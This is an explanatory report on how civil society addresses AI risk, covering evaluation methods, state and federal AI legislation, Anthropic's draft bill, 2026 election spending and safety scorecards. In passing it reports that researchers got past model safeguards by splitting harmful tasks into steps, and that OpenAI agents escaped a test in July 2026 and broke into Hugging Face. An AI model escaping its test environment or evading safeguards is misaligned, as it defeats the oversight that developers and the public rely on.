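# Civil society and AI risk: campaigns, whistleblower support, community preparedness and open-source safety tools

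## What civil society does about AI risk, and how its effect can be judged

Civil society consists of organised groups and individuals who act for public ends outside government and company management. It includes non-profits, unions, volunteer networks, and company staff acting on their own account. In AI, they focus largely on frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these groups worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, though laws on the subject set their own thresholds. Others work on fraud, discrimination or surveillance.

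Civil society groups work on AI risk in four main ways. Campaigners press for laws and for changes in company conduct. Lawyers and support groups help insiders disclose dangers. Researchers and programmers build and run public safety tests, and community groups prepare people and services to withstand harm. This activity is easy to count, but it is hard to show that it made anyone safer. The methods for measuring that effect come largely from development aid and political science.

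### Who counts

A United Nations panel gave a similar definition in 2004, which is reproduced in *Civil Society*, a guide from UNRIC, a UN information centre. The panel included associations that citizens join voluntarily to advance their interests and ideas, such as trade unions, professional associations and academia, and excluded profit-making and governing. ESCWA's *Civil society organizations*, a UN glossary entry, notes that some definitions include the media and private schools while others exclude them. An entry in Gaois, an Irish terminology service, states that no definition is commonly accepted.

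A non-profit that takes money from an AI company is still part of civil society if the company does not run it, though the funding affects how far to trust its findings. Industry associations are different because their member companies direct them. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Civil Society Organizations (CSOs)* excludes business associations for its purposes.

An employee who signs an open letter is acting as part of civil society, even though they act as part of the company at work. The UN definition refers to associations, so it fits an individual signatory poorly. The wider definition suits AI better because one employee may know something that no outside group can find out.

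A non-profit that tests a model with free software published by a government institute is part of civil society, but the institute is still part of government.

People also move between assessing AI developers and working for them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic scoring of how much AI developers disclose, reports that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and he had no further part in the project.

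### Why outsiders matter

Companies hold most of the information about their own models. The average developer in the index scored 40 out of 100, and disclosure was poorest on training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Developers tend to publish evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. But Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Outsiders cannot easily build an equivalent model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

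In *Civil Society*, Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue that governments also struggle to hire the necessary talent and so depend on consultants or the AI companies themselves throughout policymaking. There are also few binding rules. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described most risk management as voluntary and judged the new transparency laws in places such as the European Union, South Korea and California too recent to assess in detail. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but outside checks on compliance were limited.

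Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. A person whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image may never have used the product that made it, and the company does not suffer the harm. Such people seldom take part in decisions by companies and governments. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI* observes that many key processes exclude civil society and marginalised communities altogether. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, finds it unclear how far officials take outside views into account when they do ask for them. Two public consultations before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 drew more than 11,000 contributions, but that number is little evidence of their influence.

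Some scholars reply that companies must do most of the work of managing risk because only they have the expertise and resources. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* accepts that company expertise is necessary but argues that firms lack the independence to monitor themselves, and that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. This argument is stronger for monitoring than for technical diagnosis, where outsiders without access can make serious mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that public information is often misleading and may not reveal major risks.

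### From information to absorbed harm

Civil society usually affects AI governance in steps. Someone obtains information about a model or a company, works out what it means, and publishes it or passes it to an authority. A legislature, regulator, court or company board then responds, and someone enforces the response. Some harm still occurs, and the people affected have to cope with it.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts an older case that shows most of the chain. In October 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook defended the categories, then removed them for housing, credit and employment advertisements about three months later. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge alleging that another Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements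 only to men. The ACLU's lawyers had trouble finding plaintiffs, because users cannot know which advertisements they are not seeing. Facebook's response to the original report had been narrow, and outsiders had little means of checking what remained.

Weakness at one step can waste good work at the others. Suppose each of the five steps before absorption (obtaining, interpreting, passing on, responding, enforcing) has a 70% chance of success, independent of the others. All five then succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Real steps are not independent, but the example shows why a well-researched report can still have no effect.

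Campaigns mainly try to influence how decision-makers respond to AI risk and whether that response is enforced. CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, credits advocacy in Brazil with successfully opposing a weak, self-regulatory approach to AI that companies had lobbied for. In federal countries, a victory at state level may not last, because a federal law can displace (pre-empt) state laws on the same matter.

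The chain starts with support for whistleblowers, current or former insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he described the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles. A series of federal inquiries followed. The law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of equity, blacklisting or other punishment, for a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who speaks, about what and to whom. Companies can also buy silence in advance with a non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise the company.

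Public safety testing supplies information and helps to interpret it. Much of it relies on open-source tools (software whose code anyone may inspect, run and change) and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or investigate its incidents. In some tests that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers got past a model's safeguards by breaking a harmful task into smaller steps.

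Community preparedness is the last step. It aims to build societal resilience, the capacity of a society to avoid, withstand and recover from harm that AI causes or enables. For example, a volunteer group might teach older people to hang up on a suspicious call that seems to come from a relative, then ring the relative back on a known number. This work needs no company's cooperation and still helps when every earlier step has failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) added resilience to its research agenda as a fourth pillar, alongside risk assessment, development and control, as gaps in prevention became apparent. It estimates that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a safeguard that only the leading companies apply may not prevent misuse for long.

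### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators of aid programmes have long distinguished what a project produces from what it changes. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* uses OECD definitions, in which an output is a product or service and an outcome is the short-term or medium-term effect of outputs, usually a change in how people or organisations behave. Impact comes later. For AI risk, a report is an output, a changed rule is an outcome, and less harm is the impact. According to the foreword of the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), affected communities now use monitoring and evaluation to hold decision-makers to account.

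The transparency index shows the difference between outputs and outcomes. Its published scores are outputs. When the team asked companies to submit standard reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which is an outcome. The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from the method, since the team had rewritten the indicators and added companies, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Nobody has shown whether any of this disclosure reduced harm.

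A rule change may also fail to reduce harm. The Knight Institute's essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded by building a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

To credit an action with a result, an evaluator needs to know its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. If a company would have adopted a policy six months later anyway, a campaign gained six months of that policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, and estimating it is harder for results further removed from the campaign's output. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS* explains that outside factors affect distant results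 more, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison may be enough for results close to the output.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. A published document is enough to prove an output. Proving an outcome requires changed text or conduct that someone can inspect. Proving that a campaign caused the change requires evidence that fits that explanation better than rival explanations. CIVICUS's statement about Brazil is not enough by itself to prove this, because it is an advocacy body's account of its own side's success. Proving impact requires a measure of harm and something to compare it with.

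### Testing rival explanations

Experiments are rarely possible here because nobody can assign campaigns to parliaments at random. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* describes evaluators' growing interest in process tracing, a method for such cases. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator lists the possible causes of a decision, works out what traces each would have left, and checks the record for them. Punton and Welle, in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, discuss its use in evaluating advocacy, including Oxfam's contribution to universal health care in Ghana.

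Collier sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little; rivals weaken slightly | It loses a little |
| Hoop | It stays in contention; rivals weaken somewhat | It is out |
| Smoking gun | It stands confirmed; rivals weaken substantially | It loses some ground |
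| Doubly decisive | It stands confirmed and rivals are out | It is out |

Collier notes in a 2019 addendum that later researchers replaced these rough categories with degrees of probability, using Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the odds on an explanation after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. If the odds that a campaign caused a decision start even, and a memo would turn up 30% of the time if it did and 2% of the time if it did not, finding the memo raises the odds to 15 to 1. Failing to find it lowers them only to about 0.7 to 1, because such a memo usually wouldn't turn up even if the campaign had caused the decision. BetterEvaluation, a resource for evaluators, cautions that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available.

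### An invented case

In January, a coalition starts a campaign for a hypothetical AI company, Larkfield, to publish full evaluation results before each release, signed by an outside reviewer. In April, customers sue, alleging that Larkfield misled them about its testing. In June, the state passes a law that requires summaries of results, for large models only, from the following January. In September, Larkfield announces that it will publish full results for every model, signed by an outside reviewer. The coalition claims a victory, but the lawsuit or the law could instead explain the decision. Larkfield may also have been going to publish the results anyway because its business clients wanted them.

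The investigator would check dates first, because they can rule out an explanation. If a draft with the same terms dates from the previous December, the campaign did not originate the policy. The campaign may still have brought its launch forward, so the investigator would look for a planned launch date in the draft.

A policy that borrowed the statute's definitions, covered only large models and began in January would point strongly to compliance with the law. Larkfield's policy goes further than the law requires, and compliance cannot explain the additional commitments. Other companies under the same law offer a comparison. If those that faced neither a campaign nor a lawsuit publish only summaries, something other than the law led Larkfield to publish more. The best evidence that the lawsuit had an effect would be a settlement that obliges the company to publish. Without a settlement,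 a lawyer's memo to the board, or a board vote days after a ruling that let the case proceed, would be weaker evidence.

The reviewer's signature is the best evidence of the campaign's influence, since neither the law nor the lawsuit calls for one. If Larkfield copied the coalition's wording, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the campaign influenced this clause, though an investigator would still need to check whether another company had used the same words earlier.

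Larkfield's own explanation may be unreliable. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, cites the political scientist Nathaniel Beck, who doubts that policymakers' accounts of their decisions can reveal what caused them. Collier's exercises also draw attention to statements by people who opposed the constraint. An executive who fought the new policy and complained in private that the campaign had forced it on the company is a more reliable source than its press office or the coalition's fundraisers.

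The causes may also have worked together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations exceedingly rare. If the coalition also won the votes that passed the law, then evidence that the law mattered is partly evidence that the campaign did. Credit then becomes difficult to divide. If Larkfield would have acted only under all three pressures, removing any one would have prevented the policy, so the whole effect can be credited to each. If any one would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero even though together they produced the policy. The evidence that would settle which case holds is mostly in the board's internal papers, which outsiders seldom see without a court order or a leak.

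## How campaigns win or lose AI laws

Legislatures publish each draft of a bill and record who voted for it, so a campaign for a law is easier to trace than a decision inside a company. An investigator can compare what campaigners asked for with what passed and date each change. But a bill can lose its main clauses in private talks with a governor or a party leader, and those talks remain hidden.

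### The parts of a campaign

Campaigners usually start by drafting model text, then look for a legislator to introduce it as a bill. In California, that legislator is called the bill's "author" and the outside group behind it is called the "sponsor", though elsewhere "sponsor" normally means the legislator.

Campaigns also need a coalition. A legislator who gives little thought to catastrophic risk may care about children, jobs or performers' rights, so campaigners look for partners with credibility on those subjects. Witnesses from both sides testify at committee hearings, and the bill's author trades amendments for votes. Supporters write to legislators and phone them, and donors reward or punish them at the next election.

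Campaigners commission polls to persuade legislators that a vote is politically safe, but when few voters know about a bill, the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported that large majorities supported California's SB 1047. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more voters against it than for it.

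### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth-led group Encode Justice. The bill covered "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May.

Opposition grew over the summer. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. In August Wiener accepted amendments, several of which Anthropic had proposed. The amendments dropped a planned state regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing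 that Congress should set the rules. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. The Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that it could therefore miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, who had written against the bill. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Wiener broadened another bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

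| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
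| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, its focus on size, does not explain well why he later signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it concentrates even more on the largest companies. The bills differ more in the duties they impose, which suggests that the weight of SB 1047's obligations, and the opposition they attracted, mattered more than the threshold. This is not conclusive, because by 2025 Newsom also had a report from his own advisers.

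The advisers deserve much of the credit for SB 53's content, since their recommendations came before the July rewrite and match it closely. But Newsom sought their advice when he vetoed SB 1047, so the failed campaign for that bill probably led to SB 53. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September came too late to have influenced most of the text, but it may have made the bill easier to sign. Industry opposition is the most likely reason for the bill's omissions.

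New York's campaign ended in a similar compromise. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes won large majorities for the RAISE Act in June 2025, 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. Their bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislators agreed to replace much of the text, including the prohibition, with language modelled on California's SB 53. New York's campaigners had been able to cite the California law as a precedent, but Hochul was also able to insist on its weaker text.

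### The moratorium and what followed

A federal moratorium could have made both state laws unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules restrict budget bills to fiscal matters, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

State attorneys general from both parties opposed the measure, along with Republican governors, unions and child-safety groups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an opinion article and proposed a federal transparency standard instead, according to the news report *In 10 years, all bets are off*.

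On 29 June Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. Opponents said the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew her support the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting against.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz voted for removal, because his deal had collapsed and the clause no longer had enough votes to survive. The decisive step was Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal. She said that children, creators and conservatives needed protection from technology companies, and Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. Most of the credit therefore seems to belong to child-safety groups, the music industry and state officials. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also lobbied,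 but little in Blackburn's explanation suggests that their argument changed her mind.

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, but the White House had other ways to influence states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. A House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The timing is consistent with White House influence,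 though a vote count from before the letter would be better evidence. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have narrowed. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced in July, had no general freeze but would still bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. Obernolte had not accepted her changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,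 2026) described them.

### The case against state AI laws

Technology companies' main argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules would be costly to follow. Supporters of state laws reply that states have copied one another. New York took language from California, and HB 286 used California's computing threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does. This is a good reply for rules on frontier models, but a weaker one for state laws on hiring, insurance and chatbots, which vary more. Supporters also point out that Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so pre-emption alone would remove state rules without replacing them.

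Opponents also say that regulation hurts small firms. Revenue and computing thresholds exempt those firms from most duties, but some critics of SB 1047 argued that it would harm them indirectly. Start-ups often build on open-weight models from large developers, and a developer that feared liability for other people's modifications might stop releasing them. That objection is weaker against SB 53, which has no duty of reasonable care.

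A third complaint is that catastrophic risk is speculative and lawmakers should wait for evidence. The law firm Baker Botts notes, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Advocates reply that reporting rules exist to gather evidence before a disaster. They can now also cite real incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is a stronger argument for a duty to report than for any particular power to shut models down.

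### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed pre-emption unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed this the same day, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports.

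Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the bill's enforcement provisions, which caused most of the dispute. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and disputed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026) also made detailed criticisms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, as did Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours.

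| The draft | Anthropic's account | The critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Pre-emption should be narrow and buy a stronger national standard; the company will revise the wording | States lose their main frontier AI laws, and the standard they get in return is weak |
| Only the Commerce Department can seek to halt a model, through one federal court in Washington | Courts must act fast in an emergency but also guard against abuse | Wiblin: orders lapse after 45 days, and Commerce must prove that nothing milder would work |
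| The danger must be imminent and threaten over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The figures come from California law, and it is probably time to review them | Mowshowitz: the Hugging Face break-in would not have met them |
| Evaluators register with Commerce, and developers may pay them | Proposals on evaluators' qualifications will follow | Hashim: evaluators can certify themselves and will compete to be undemanding |

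Wiblin also found a drafting error. The draft lists the power to halt an imminently dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but does not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would keep the power. He and Hashim both conclude that the draft is meant to take it away.

Anthropic and its critics agree on most of what the draft does, but disagree about whether abusing the power to halt a model is a greater danger than failing to use it. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable", and thought it gave auditors better access to information. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*,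 quotes Bullock's view that a hostile president could most easily abuse the powers that Anthropic had cut back.

This explains the limits on federal power but not those on the states, and on the latter the critics have the better argument. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. A judge would still guard against abuse, but one reluctant official could no longer block action.

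By 20 October, the company had said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This promise came before the November elections, so they cannot explain it. Cimino's statement responded to four specific criticisms, which is strong evidence that the critics caused the change. But he conceded little. He offered to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model, but he did not offer states the power to order a halt. In a letter to Newsom on 15 October, the company had opposed requirements to build "kill switches" for entire models, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Cimino's concession would therefore let states pass a rule that Anthropic was opposing in California.

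A larger shift came on 30 November, when Amodei published an outline for legislation that treats federal law as a minimum and lets states be stricter, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The critics may have caused this too, but by then Democrats had won both houses of Congress and Trahan had published a revision with the same principle. Without the company's internal drafts, outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed. Some legislators want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

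### Money and votes in November 2026

AI companies and their investors took part in the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

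Estimates of AI super PAC spending on the midterms differ. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a tracker limited to House and Senate seats counted $79 million from all AI super PACs.

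Leading the Future had the better win rate, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But it put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists competitive contests where AI money was spent, using figures from Stan, White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

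| Race | Main AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (groups linked to Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
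| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican (Leading the Future); over $1 million against him (Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation) | Flint lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary (Public First) | Marques lost the general election |

Democratic seat gains across the country explain most of these results more simply than AI does. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If candidates' positions on AI had decided these races, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future backed. Five races are too few to test this properly, though.

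The New York primary is hard to interpret, even though it involved no contest between parties. Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, lost despite having more money on his side. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The attack on Bores also led to protests from OpenAI's employees, after which Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports.

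Research on earlier elections suggests that campaign spending will have small effects in November. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. It did find effects in primaries, where party labels cannot guide voters. This gives some support to the two networks' decision to spend $50.7 million on primaries. To measure the effect of the AI money in 2026, a researcher would need similar races without it for comparison, but the committees did not choose their races at random.

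Public opinion may have mattered more than the spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56% considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But that question covers both subjects. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices has not endorsed safety audits, and campaigners overread such votes when they count them as support for frontier AI regulation.

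Money may also affect how legislators act once elected, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. On the other side, Public First supported Rutinel and Wiener, who wrote two of the best-known state AI laws and will enter the House. Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, though, so they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

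## Pressure on AI companies from watchdogs and their own staff

A company can change its conduct without waiting for a legislature, though it can reverse the change just as easily. Campaigners who cannot get a law passed, or do not expect one in time, therefore press companies directly. They cannot force a company to act, so they have to make refusing worse for the company than agreeing.

### Why a company gives way

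| What the company wants to protect | What a campaign can threaten | What it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Its ability to hire and keep staff | Resignations, refusals to work, candidates who turn down jobs | A commitment that makes the company easier to join |
| Its reputation | Publicity about a specific broken promise | Public credit for keeping it |
| Investors' money | Delay or legal doubt over a funding round | A settlement before the deadline |
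| Freedom from lawsuits | A plaintiff entitled to sue, or an official who can | An end to the case |
| Freedom from regulation | A bill with a real chance of passing | Support for a lighter rule that also binds competitors |

Staff probably exert the strongest pressure at frontier AI companies, because few other people can do their work. Wiblin argues that companies give way partly because many employees want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys. Employees showed their power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. But staff pressure helps safety only when staff want it to, and in this case they used it to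 restore an executive whom the board distrusted.

A staff petition is weaker if nobody expects the signatories to quit. In 2018 hundreds of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google did not renew it. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports that about 600 employees signed a similar petition in 2026, but Google kept its deal for classified military work. Competition may also explain the difference. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* notes that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. If Google had refused, it would have left the business to them.

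Lawsuits can prompt companies to act quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later the company announced parental controls. It may already have been developing them, but the suit gave it a strong reason to hurry. Investors seldom press for safety on their own initiative, but they respond to anything that puts a deal at risk.

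### Comparing promises with conduct

A watchdog starts with a document an AI company has published, such as a safety framework describing how the company will manage severe risks. Because companies edit these documents, the watchdog saves dated copies and checks each new model against the version in force when the model was released.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually contains them. A draft of xAI's framework had also set limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyber-attacks, and the final version left the limits out.

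This method fails when a company's promise is vague. Most companies in the study used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and nobody can prove that a company failed to consider something.

California's SB 53 gives some of these comparisons legal force, because a large developer that violates its own framework can face a state fine of up to $1 million. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

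### What goes into a grade

Scorecards combine many such comparisons into a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The table shows the four highest-ranked companies.

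| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall (points out of 4.3) | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

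Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute averages their grades, then gives the six domains equal weight, so an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator less than 2%.

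Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with 2.28 points, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had two of them each raised one grade from C to C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Some indicators overlap with the institute's own campaigns. One gives companies credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against developing superintelligence. Sneha Revanur, one of the reviewers, founded Encode, which had fought OpenAI over its corporate structure. Readers can use the evidence the institute publishes to check whether the grades are fair, but the panel is not neutral in these disputes.

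A more serious limit is that the institute relies on company disclosures, which it cannot verify. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing the company's broad range of tests. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, began when OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests.

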